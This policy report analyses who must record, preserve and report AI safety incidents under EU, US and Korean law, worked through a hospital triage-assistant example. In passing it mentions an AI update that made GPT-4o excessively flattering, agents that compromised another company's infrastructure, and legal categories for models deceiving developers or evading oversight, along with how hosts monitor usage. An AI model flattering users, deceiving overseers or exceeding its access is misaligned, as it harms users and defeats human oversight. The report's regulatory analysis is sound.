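# Safety-Data and Incident-Reporting Duties for Firms That Deploy or Build on Foundation Models

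## Who builds and runs an AI system, and what safety data does each firm hold?

Safety data are records of how an AI system behaves: logs, test results, complaints, near misses and incident reports. Safety-data duties require firms to keep these records and to tell others when the system fails. Most laws on advanced AI place these duties on the companies that train foundation models, which are models trained on broad data that other firms can adapt to many tasks. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue for collecting reports of harm after release because even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious failure. Those failures mostly come to light in finished products and in daily work, where the company that trained the model is often absent.

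### The chain of firms

The model developer trains the foundation model. A downstream builder modifies that model or builds a product on it. A deployer is a firm or public body that uses the finished system in its own work or offers it to others. The host runs the model on its servers. OpenAI hosts its own models, while Microsoft hosts Mistral Large, which the French company Mistral developed (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024, *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*). Nearly all AI products depend on a few large cloud companies for computing and storage, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025). People affected by the system, such as patients or job applicants, may have no contract with any of these firms.

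One firm can hold several of these roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot. The same firm may therefore be upstream of one organisation and downstream of another.

Sources also use these terms differently. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) uses "deployer" for the firm that adapts a model for a specific use, which is a downstream builder in the terms above. The EU AI Act also uses "provider" for whoever places a model or system on the market under its own name, which can be a model developer or a downstream builder. The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, apply "deployer" much more broadly, to anyone who intentionally used the system in the event. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched recorded incidents to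 company filings and found that in one case the database listed the hackers who had exploited Meta's AI system as deployers alongside Meta. The paper replaced the database's labels with roles assigned under the EU definitions, which exclude a person who uses an AI system privately.

### A triage assistant and its records

Suppose a software firm builds a patient-triage assistant on another company's foundation model, and a hospital uses the assistant in its emergency department. A nurse types in the patient's complaint and vital signs. The assistant fetches the patient's history from the hospital's record system and suggests how urgent the case is, and the nurse accepts or overrides the suggestion. The software firm wrote the system prompt (the standing instructions sent to the model with every request) and the scaffolding (the code that assembles each request and connects the model to other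 software). The hospital decided who may use the assistant and which records it can open.

If the assistant rates a man with chest pain as routine, an investigator needs records from several places to find out why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes of such failures into three groups. System factors are features of the design, such as training data, the system prompt or the scaffolding. Contextual factors are the circumstances of a particular use, such as an unclear request or a tool that did not respond. Cognitive errors are failures in how the system observes, understands, decides or acts.

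Two cases show that finding the cause of a failure can depend on holding the right record. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI tentatively explained that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined badly. No customer could have established that from its own logs. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The cause was an altered system prompt, which a dated copy of the configuration would reveal immediately. The triage assistant could fail in either way. It could also fail because the hospital's record system timed out and the model never received the man's cardiac history.

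The safety data each firm holds depends on how the software firm obtains the model. The software firm may send requests through an interface to a model on someone else's servers, or it may download the model's weights (its learned numerical parameters) and run its own copy. The table shows what each firm is likely to hold in each case, though contracts can change this.

| Safety data | Model reached through an interface | Downloaded weights |
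|---|---|---|
| Training records and tests of the model | Model developer | Model developer for the original; software firm for any further training it carries out |
| Tests of the finished assistant | Software firm; hospital, if it ran a trial | The same |
| Prompts and outputs | Software firm and the model's host, for as long as each keeps them | Software firm, or the hospital if the model runs on its machines; any cloud company they rent from may also process them |
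| Tool calls | Software firm; the host for the part that passes through the model; the hospital's record system for each access | Software firm or hospital |
| Configuration | Software firm for prompt and scaffolding; hospital for local settings; model developer for changes to the model itself | Software firm and hospital, including the exact copy of the model in use |
| Staff overrides | Hospital; software firm, if the nurse enters the override in the product | The same |
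| Patient harm | Hospital, later clinics and the patient | The same |

When the assistant looks up a patient's history, the model usually produces only a tool call, which is a request for the lookup. The software firm's code carries out the request and sends the result back to the model as part of the next prompt. The host can therefore see the model's request for a medication list and the result, but not whether the list was out of date or the code opened the wrong patient's file.

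When users or applications access a model through an interface, the host receives and processes their prompts. The host may be a different company from the model developer, so the developer does not necessarily see the prompts. The host may also be limited in how it uses the data. Stein and colleagues note that users and application developers often expect privacy from the host, although hosts may still process anonymised usage data for safety monitoring and commercial purposes.

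If the model runs on downloaded weights, its developer receives no usage data automatically. The host is the cloud company if the software firm rents servers from one, or the hospital if it runs the model on its own hardware. Stein and colleagues expect that small, scattered hosts like the hospital would make it difficult to collect usage data at scale. The last two rows of the table stay the same, because overrides and injuries occur in the hospital however it gets the model.

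The same paper divides what can be learned after release into three types. Model integration and usage information covers which application providers build on a model, in which industries, and with what volume of requests. Hosts usually have this information. Application usage information covers what people do with a product, including the intended use of a request, the degree of tool use and the chat logs. It usually comes from application developers. Impact and incident information covers harms, near misses and wider social effects. For most of this third type, the paper describes direct observation as a better source than company data.

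They argue that governments should link the three. The triage case shows why. Three missed emergencies in 200 assessments are a much higher failure rate than three in 200,000, and the hospital that knows of these misses does not know how many other hospitals use the same model. The host may be able to count the requests but does not know who fell ill. Some of these figures also create a bad incentive, because a firm that must publish how much misuse it detects has a reason to detect less.

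One case shows how fragile a healthcare provider's records can be. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy London man in his twenties who was invited to a diabetic eye screening. His family doctor's practice used Annie, an Anima Health tool that drafts summaries of incoming medical documents. He had gone to hospital with tonsillitis, but the summary in his file described chest pain, probable angina and type 2 diabetes, and gave the source as a "Health Hospital" in "Health City". According to a health service representative, a staff member noticed the mistake and began to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version. The correction, which would have been the best evidence of the failure, therefore never reached the file. The error surfaced only because a nurse at a routine blood test questioned the diagnosis and looked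 through the record with the patient.

### Five duties that pass for one

Incident reporting involves at least five separate jobs. Suppose the man with chest pain has a cardiac arrest in the waiting room.

A duty to record would have required the software firm's product to log, at the moment of the rating, what the nurse entered, what the model returned and which system prompt was running. Nobody can create that log afterwards. A duty to preserve requires the firm and the hospital to suspend their usual deletion and keep the entries unaltered for a set period. A duty to pass on information applies between firms. The hospital informs the software firm, which perhaps informs the model developer, or the developer discovers a flaw and informs the customers who need to know. A duty to report is owed to a public authority. A duty to investigate requires someone to find out why the rating was wrong.

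A firm can meet one of these duties and fail the others. The hospital could notify a regulator the same afternoon and find a week later that the software firm had already deleted the prompts. For this reason, Ezell and colleagues make separate recommendations on what an incident report should include and on what developers and deployers should retain and give to investigators on request. The retained material has to include more than computer logs. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) adds the organisational context: documented safeguards, approvals, and the route by which staff escalate a problem. For the hospital, that would include its rules on when a nurse may overrule the assistant.

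A full archive of triage conversations also poses a greater privacy risk than a short notice to an authority, because the archive contains private medical information that someone may steal, while the notice need not name any patient. Sidhu and colleagues accept that data minimisation and full traceability are in tension. They also find no agreement on whether a report should supply enough detail to establish the cause of an event or simply flag that the event deserves investigation. Flagging an event requires far less of the firm that files the report.

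Firms seldom report incidents voluntarily. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents involving companies that file with the US securities regulator and found that the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of them. The true share may well be lower, because the incidents came from public databases, which omit events that nobody made public.

### Incidents and near misses

In ordinary use, an incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The main definitions differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident.

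The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts an event as an AI incident only if actual harm results. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that "could plausibly lead" to such harm is an AI hazard, a category that includes near misses. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) includes both harm and near harm in its definition of an incident, which is an alleged harm or near-harm event in which an AI system is implicated. Near harm requires a chain of events that could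 readily have ended in harm had some factor independent of the system not prevented it.

An event at a Nevada hospital counts as a hazard under the OECD's definition, because the feared injury never happened, but the AI Incident Database lists it as an incident in *Incident 1374* (2026). Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure and the hospital's AI system flagged possible sepsis. Protocol then called for intravenous fluids. The nurse, Adam Hart, saw a dialysis catheter and refused to give them, because her failing kidneys might not clear the fluid and it could end up in her lungs. A physician overheard the argument and ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. The database entry relies on a single press article and lists the alert's developer as unknown. The event took place some years before the article,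 but nobody recorded when, so the entry uses the article's publication date.

The requirement of an independent factor is hard to apply to the triage assistant. Atherton and McGregor would usually not count a case where a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because the safeguard is built in. They also allow that an AI system can include human operators and organisational workflows. If hospital procedure requires a nurse to check every rating, the check could therefore be either an outside intervention or part of the system under their guide. If it is part of the system, most overrides would not be counted, even though they are the most common sign that the assistant is getting things wrong.

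Practice can be looser than either definition. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, its public monitor uses language models to sort news stories into incidents and hazards. In February 2026 the monitor labelled a study as an incident. In the study, ChatGPT Health, a medical guidance tool, failed to recommend emergency care in over half of serious cases, but the entry identifies no injured patient (OECD, *Study Finds ChatGPT Health AI Fails in Emergency Medical Triage*, 2026). Atherton and McGregor would probably file the same study as an "issue", their term for harm that has yet to occur or be detected, so counts from the two collections are not comparable. Sidhu and colleagues also list repeated failures as an open problem. If one fault in the foundation model misleads nurses in forty hospitals, it is unclear whether that makes one incident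 or many.

Statutes mostly attach duties to narrower terms than "incident", such as "serious incident" in the EU AI Act and "critical safety incident" in California's SB 53.

### Ways to decide whom a duty covers

A law that creates any of the five duties must also specify which firms owe it. A role-based test assigns the duty by legal category, so the software firm would owe it as a provider and the hospital as a deployer. A sector-based test assigns it by the firm's industry or the listed field in which its system operates, which is health care for both firms. A functional test assigns it by what the firm or its system does, such as changing the model's safeguards, controlling the logs or letting the assistant act without supervision.

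## What does the law already require of firms that did not train the model?

The EU AI Act assigns safety-data duties to firms across the supply chain according to their role. The software firm that built the triage assistant would owe duties as the provider of an AI system, and the hospital would owe others as its deployer. Most of these duties have yet to take effect, and in July 2026 the EU postponed its main rules for high-risk systems. The only incident-reporting duty in the Act that clearly binds anyone today applies to companies that train the most capable models. US state legislation also focuses on those companies.

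### What a deployer would have to do in the EU

These duties depend on sector as well as role, because they cover only "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs outside safety approval under listed EU laws, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because its intended use appears in Annex III of the Act, which includes hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. The hospital would therefore owe these duties for the triage assistant but not for a chatbot that drafts its newsletter.

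*Article 26*, in the European Commission's official online text, requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it operates. They must also keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, sets a different rule.

Deployers must keep only logs "under their control", so the hospital has to keep only what its own systems store, which may leave out most prompts and outputs. Article 19 sets the same six-month minimum for logs that the provider controls. A company that only hosts the model is neither provider nor deployer, so these rules do not require it to keep any logs. Six months may also be too short if a missed diagnosis comes to light a year later.

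Deployers must report what they learn, and must report more serious findings faster. They must send ordinary monitoring results to the provider "where relevant". If the hospital has reason to think the assistant may endanger patients even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and stop using the system. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authority.

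Near misses can reach the authority only through the notice of risk. Suppose nurses override 30 dangerous ratings in a month and no patient is harmed. No serious incident has occurred, but the overrides may well show that the assistant is unsafe. A hospital that draws this conclusion has to switch the assistant off, which gives it a reason to treat the overrides as normal human oversight. Article 26 sets no number at which overrides become a risk.

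Deployers that are law enforcement authorities need not hand over sensitive operational data, and those that are banks or other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules of financial services law.

### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the Act treats an incident or malfunction of an AI system as serious if it causes, directly or indirectly, at least one of four outcomes:

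- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- the infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition requires actual harm or an actual breach of fundamental rights, so it excludes what the OECD calls hazards. Its scope depends largely on how authorities interpret "indirectly" and "serious". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) proposes interpretations of both terms.

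Under the draft, causation depends on whether the harm would have occurred, or probably would have, without the incident. Indirect causes count. In one example, which closely resembles the triage case, an AI system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. The nurse's acceptance of the rating therefore does not prevent the assistant from counting as an indirect cause of the cardiac arrest.

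The draft also limits causation to use in line with the system's intended purpose or reasonably foreseeable misuse, and excludes "unexpected errors by the system-users". This could remove many such cases. If the nurse mistyped the man's blood pressure, the software firm could argue that the error was hers. The hospital could reply that typing errors are foreseeable in an emergency department and that the product should have caught an impossible reading. The first party to make this judgment decides whether the authority hears of the event, and both firms have an interest in the answer.

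The draft defines serious harm to health fairly broadly. The category includes life-threatening illness, temporary impairment of a bodily function, a hospital stay that the patient would not otherwise have needed or that lasts longer than it should have, and medical intervention to prevent a life-threatening injury or an impairment. If the nurse corrects the rating at her desk, there is nothing to report. But the same error may be a serious incident if a doctor notices it an hour later and the man needs unplanned treatment to avert a heart attack, even if he recovers fully.

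The draft is much narrower on fundamental rights. The statute does not describe these breaches as "serious", but the European Commission would require reports only of infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates by gender or ethnicity. The Commission says authorities would otherwise receive reports that need no action. However, large-scale discrimination is hard to see from inside one organisation. If the assistant underrates chest pain in women, each hospital may see a few cases that look like bad luck, while the pattern appears only in data pooled from many hospitals.

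Disruption to critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. The draft's examples include physical infrastructure that needs rebuilding and patient records that nobody can reliably restore. An outage that closes an emergency department for a day would not meet this part of the definition, though it could still qualify if a patient were seriously harmed. As a rough minimum, property damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price.

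### What the provider would have to do

The software firm's duties begin before anything goes wrong. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to follow a written monitoring plan for collecting and analysing data, including data from deployers, on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. The Act originally required the Commission to impose a standard template for the plan. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Providers can now fit the plan to their own organisation, but authorities may find it harder to compare data across providers.

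When a serious incident occurs, the provider must report it to the market surveillance authority (the national product-safety regulator) of the country where it occurred. The European Commission's *Article 73*, the official text as amended in July 2026, sets three outer limits:

| Event | Latest report | What starts the duty to report immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days after becoming aware | Awareness of the event |
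| Death of a person | 10 days after becoming aware | A suspected or established causal link |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days after becoming aware | An established causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one |

A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms the shared interests of people in several member states. The European Commission's draft names public health as one of these interests, and it applies the two-day limit only if the breach is also a serious incident. If a fault misleads nurses in forty hospitals across three countries and also involves a breach of EU law, the software firm's deadline could therefore shrink from 15 days to two. A single hospital would probably not know that the shorter limit applied.

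A provider that lacks the full facts can file an incomplete report and finish it later. After filing, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures, and national authorities must immediately report every serious incident to the Commission.

Article 73 also protects evidence by requiring the provider to inform the authorities before it carries out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The Commission's draft treats software updates, configuration changes, overwritten training data and modified log files as possible alterations. The software firm will probably want to correct a faulty system prompt before another patient arrives. It can, but it has to notify the authorities first, and it would be wise to save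 a copy of the old prompt.

The rule binds only the provider of the system. If the assistant runs on a model that another company hosts, that company can replace the model version a week later. The software firm would then still have its own logs but could not rerun the man's case on the same model.

Under Article 99 of the Act, breaches of Article 26 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Article 99 does not list Article 73, so national law largely determines the penalty for a provider's late report. For systems that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, supervises directly, the Digital Omnibus lets the Office fine firms for breaches that Article 99 omits.

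### The triage case on the clock

Suppose that the software firm launches the assistant early in 2028, after the postponed rules for Annex III have begun to apply, and that the assistant is not legally a medical device. If it were, Article 73 would limit the AI Act report to breaches of fundamental rights, and the injury would fall under medical-device law.

The man collapses on Monday 6 March and survives in intensive care. At nine on Wednesday morning, a hospital reviewer compares his chart with the assistant's rating and concludes that the rating probably delayed his treatment. The European Commission's draft takes "immediately" in Article 26 to mean within 24 hours. The following dates use that interpretation and count calendar days.

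| March 2028 | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 8, 9:00 | The hospital identifies the serious incident |
| Thursday 9, 9:00 | Latest time for the hospital to inform the software firm, any importer or distributor, and the authority |
| Friday 10, 9:00 | If the software firm has not answered, the hospital takes on the provider's duties |
| Saturday 18 | If the man has died: latest report by the hospital, if it has taken over |
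| Sunday 19 | If the man has died: latest report by the software firm |
| Thursday 23 | If the man survives: latest report by the hospital, if it has taken over |
| Friday 24 | If the man survives: latest report by the software firm |

The hospital's deadlines fall a day earlier because it learned of the incident a day earlier. These are all the latest permitted dates. If the software firm confirms on Friday 10 March that the rating probably caused the delay, it must report immediately rather than wait until the 24th.

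The deployer's reporting duty starts when it has "identified" a serious incident, so the two days between the collapse and the review do not count. Ward staff may take the event for an ordinary missed heart attack in a crowded waiting room. The hospital must monitor the system in general, but Article 26 does not require it to check the assistant's part in every bad outcome, so if it never compares charts with ratings, its duty to report may never start.

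The wording also leaves some doubt about the dates. The deadlines in Article 73 run from the day on which "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. The table assumes that the deployer's knowledge starts the deadline only once the deployer has taken over the report. If the deployer's knowledge always starts it, the software firm has one day less to report, and even less time if the hospital gives notice late. If the man dies on 13 March, a week after his collapse, it is also unclear whether the ten days run from the original notice or from news of the death.

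The scheme demands the most of a deployer when the provider cannot be reached. Under Article 26, if the hospital cannot reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the hospital, with the necessary changes. The Commission's draft treats a provider as unreachable after 24 hours without an answer. A small software firm with nobody on call at the weekend could easily fail to answer in that time.

The hospital would then have to report, investigate and take corrective action for a product it did not build. It could supply the chart, the nurse's entries and her account of what happened, but not the system prompt or the scaffolding, and it could not repair either of those. The phrase "with the necessary changes" may reduce the task to what a hospital can do, such as withdrawing the assistant and preserving its own records. The draft does not settle this, and its list of circumstances in which a provider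 counts as unreachable ends in an unfilled placeholder.

### The model developer's separate duty

Article 55 applies to companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. They must track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives the threshold for this category as 10^25 floating-point operations (a count of the arithmetic used in training), unless the AI Office grants a waiver.

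The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines in days for these reports, while the Act does not. The Code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. According to Kodama and Chen, signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days, a serious cybersecurity breach within 5, a death within 10, and serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment within 15. They must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The reports must include a root cause analysis, and signatories must keep their documentation for at least five years, compared with a minimum of six months for a deployer's logs. Companies that decline to sign, as Meta did, must show that they comply by other means.

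The rules for systems and the rules for models are poorly connected, so a model developer can have a strict deadline for reporting an incident that nobody is obliged to tell it about. The hospital informs the software firm, and the software firm informs the national authority, but Articles 26, 72 and 73 require neither of them to inform the model developer. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the software firm and its model supplier, but under it information passes from the supplier to the firm. The Code asks signatories to tell downstream deployers and users which reporting channels exist, but using those channels is voluntary.

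Under the Omnibus, a company that supplies both the model and the finished system reports to the AI Office instead of a national authority, with exceptions that include AI in medical devices and other regulated products. The AI Office then passes the information to the authority in the provider's home country. A hospital using the system remains under national supervision if it belongs to a different company. If the hospital is in Portugal and the provider is in Ireland, the hospital's notice would normally go to the Portuguese authority, while the AI Office would forward the provider's report to the Irish one. The Omnibus requires the authorities to cooperate, and someone will have to match the hospital's notice with the provider's report.

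### What applies in December 2026

Article 26 does not apply yet. The European Union postponed the first three sections of Chapter III of the Act, which include Article 26, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. The Omnibus attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities to supervise the rules.

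It is harder to establish whether Articles 72 and 73 already apply. They belong to Chapter IX, and the Omnibus did not change that chapter's application date of 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *European Union*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, lists both articles as applicable to providers since that day, which is correct judging by the dates alone.

It is much less clear that any provider has to act on Articles 72 and 73. Both cover "high-risk AI systems", but the Omnibus postponed Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except for its outright prohibitions, which apply regardless. A triage assistant on sale today would therefore seem to be exempt. The Commission must also write equivalents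 of Articles 72 and 73 into machinery law by August 2028, in step with the other high-risk rules, which suggests that legislators expected the duties to start together. The better reading is that Article 73 has formally begun to apply but covers few or no systems. A regulator could still take the opposite view, and a cautious provider would prepare for that.

The exemption for existing products could outlast the delay. The European Union extends it to every unit of the same type and model, provided that the first unit was lawfully on the market before the deadline and the design stays the same. If the software firm launches in November 2027, it could keep selling the unchanged assistant to new hospitals for years. How long the exemption lasts will depend heavily on whether replacing the underlying foundation model counts as a significant change of design, since firms often change the models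 in their AI products. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design never changes, and this would include an assistant made for public hospitals.

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and according to Kodama and Chen, the Commission's enforcement starts in August 2026. The Commission has issued a reporting form for models covered by Article 55. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm act legal, notes that filing the form is not an admission of wrongdoing.

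The incident guidance on Article 73 still appears to be a draft, although the Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The Commission published the draft that September and took comments until 7 November. Later in November, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the first version of the Omnibus, listed the guidance among documents still in preparation. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026.

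The 24-hour reading of "immediately" is therefore a proposal and does not bind any court. Parts of the draft are also out of date. For example, it places machinery under Article 73, but the Omnibus has since moved it out. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to write guidelines on Article 26, so deployers may eventually get their own official explanation.

### State laws for frontier developers

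American state legislation, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, targets the companies that train models. SB 53 is in force. Kodama and Chen explain that it covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 floating-point operations, ten times the EU threshold. Stricter rules apply to "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

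These developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The term covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour.

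If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Every frontier developer has these duties, but the penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large ones.

The model developer would almost certainly not have to report the triage case under California's SB 53, even if it heard of the man's cardiac arrest. The law limits "catastrophic risk" to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, through specified routes such as help with biological weapons. A wrong urgency rating is also not a loss of control in any ordinary sense.

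SB 53 puts no reporting duty on the software firm or the hospital, unless one of them trains a model above the threshold. The Office of Emergency Services must accept reports from members of the public, so a hospital employee could send one voluntarily. The developer's reporting deadline starts when it discovers an incident, but downstream firms do not have to help it discover one. Developers have some duties as users of their own models. Large ones must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

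New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows SB 53, according to Kodama and Chen, but it requires incident reports within 72 hours rather than 15 days and more detail in developers' published safety frameworks. Like SB 53, it covers frontier developers, so it does not change the position of the software firm or the hospital. A laboratory that operates in both states will in practice have to meet the New York deadline. Faster reports will also tend to contain less, especially if the evidence is in a customer's logs.

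### US federal law and South Korea

The United States has no general federal law requiring companies to report dangerous AI behaviour. Older rules cover an AI incident only if it causes a particular kind of damage, according to a September 2026 explainer from the broadcaster CNA. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require notice when certain personal data leak, and federal statutes add duties for some firms in health care and finance.

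Breach-notification laws apply to whichever company suffers the breach, including downstream firms. If someone stole patients' conversations with a hospital's AI triage assistant, the hospital or the software firm would probably have to notify the patients. The laws would not apply if the assistant sent a man with a heart attack to the back of the queue, because no data would have leaked. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misleads customers about the safety of its AI, which may deter false statements but does not produce incident reports.

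Congress has debated stronger controls since July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had compromised the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. One bill would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. CNA quotes its sponsor calling it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". The bill would extend federal reporting to events that have not yet harmed anyone, which the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out. Another proposal would impose a duty of care, which is different from a duty to report each failure, and let the Secretary of Commerce seek evidence that AI companies are taking precautions.

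South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, comes closer to the EU's approach. Its main category, the "AI business operator", includes companies that develop AI and companies that offer products or services built on someone else's AI. Operators that supply "high-impact" AI, which includes uses in health care, must have plans for managing risk and protecting users, arrange human oversight, and keep records of what they did. The software firm would have these duties even though it did not train the model. A hospital that only used the assistant would probably count as a user, and users have no comparable obligations.

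For models trained above a set amount of computing power, the Korean Act also requires operators to assess risks and set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. Operators must submit the results of these measures to the science ministry. These reports cover how a company manages risk, and the duty has no equivalent to the EU's 2, 10 and 15-day limits for reporting individual events.

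| Law | Model developer | Downstream builder | Deployer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | For models with systemic risk: track, document and report serious incidents; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code of Practice | As provider of a high-risk system: keep logs for at least six months, monitor, investigate, and report within 2, 10 or 15 days | For a high-risk system: keep logs for at least six months, monitor, and inform provider and authority immediately (24 hours in the draft guidance); take over the report if the provider is unreachable | Article 55 applies; Article 26 starts in December 2027 or August 2028; Articles 72 and 73 formally apply but probably cover few or no systems yet |
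| California SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | None, unless it meets the training threshold | None; voluntary reports possible | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Report incidents within 72 hours | None, unless it qualifies as a frontier developer | None | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| US federal law | No general AI duty; cybersecurity and data-breach rules may apply | Same | Same | In force; AI bills before Congress |
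| South Korea AI Basic Act | Above the computing threshold: assess risks, monitor and respond to incidents, submit results to the ministry | For high-impact AI: manage risk, protect users, arrange oversight and keep documents | Probably none for an organisation that only uses the system | In force |

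## What do deployers and builders see that the model's developer does not?

The case for giving reporting duties to deployers and downstream builders depends on whether they hold important safety data that does not reach the model developer or the state. There is fairly good evidence that they hold such data, at least about faults in finished products. It is harder to test whether the data reaches the developer or the state, because researchers mostly work from public records, which omit what firms keep private.

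### Faults outside the model

*Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) sorts 150 production incidents by the part of the system where the failure began. Only 31 began in generation, the step in which the model produces its answer. Of the rest, 38 began in retrieval (finding the data the model works from), 29 in tools, 28 in the code that coordinates the steps, and 24 in the connections between components. Downstream builders usually run these other parts. If the triage assistant fetches the wrong patient's history, the model may give a sensible rating for the wrong person, and the developer's tests would not reveal the mistake.

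The study's selection of cases favours this result. It included only systems with at least two interacting AI components and a documented root cause. It took 97 of the incidents from the public post-mortems and issue trackers of 12 open-source projects, such as LangChain, a toolkit for building AI products. People go there to report faults in the projects' own software, so faults in the model are probably underrepresented. The finding that four in five failures began outside generation therefore shows that builders' records contain many failures with causes outside the model, but it is not a rate for AI products in general.

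Builders, in turn, may not know when the model they build on has changed. *Silent Updates* (2026) examines whether model providers publish stable version identifiers and change logs, and whether their published safety tests match the version in service. If the triage assistant's error rate jumped the day after the host replaced the model without notice, the software firm would have a precise record of the jump but no way to explain it.

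### What developers can see for themselves

Developers that host their own models can see a great deal, which is a serious objection to the idea that safety data lies mainly downstream. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of automated detection. Fast classifiers screen prompts and outputs in real time, slower and more thorough ones examine whatever the first layer flags, and other monitors periodically review aggregated logs. *Clio* (2024) describes a system that Anthropic uses to group millions of conversations into patterns of use without staff having to read them. A host with such tools might be the first to notice that the triage assistant underrates chest pain in women across many hospitals.

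How much a developer learns depends on the product. *Clio*'s usage patterns come from the Free and Pro plans of Claude.ai, Anthropic's own chatbot, so they reveal little about companies that build on Claude. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which drew on three workshops and 87 papers for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, cites an earlier finding that developers do not know how customers use their models unless deployers monitor use and share what they learn. That is true of downloaded weights but too strong for hosted models, although even a host does not learn what happens afterward, for example to a patient.

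Law and contracts further limit what the developer can see. Rao and colleagues note that activity logs may contain personal data that a firm cannot legally share without consent, and that privacy promises to business customers can also block sharing. Deployers also lack some information. Workshop participants complained that they did not know which AI systems their staff used, particularly on personal devices. If a nurse pastes a patient's symptoms into a consumer chatbot, the developer may have a record of it while the hospital has none.

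Hosts also depend on people to notice failures. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024, including those in its Azure OpenAI service. People reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in other cloud services. Automated monitors detected the rest. False alarms made up 11.0% of monitor detections in the generative AI services and 3.8% in the others.

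One monitor in the study raises an alarm if more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. It would catch a crash but not a wrong urgency rating, because the rating still arrives on time and in the right format. Users often reported this kind of failure, where the service returns a bad answer without an error. Problems reported by people also took longer to resolve than those detected by monitors, partly because a monitor's alert often includes diagnostic information and repair instructions.

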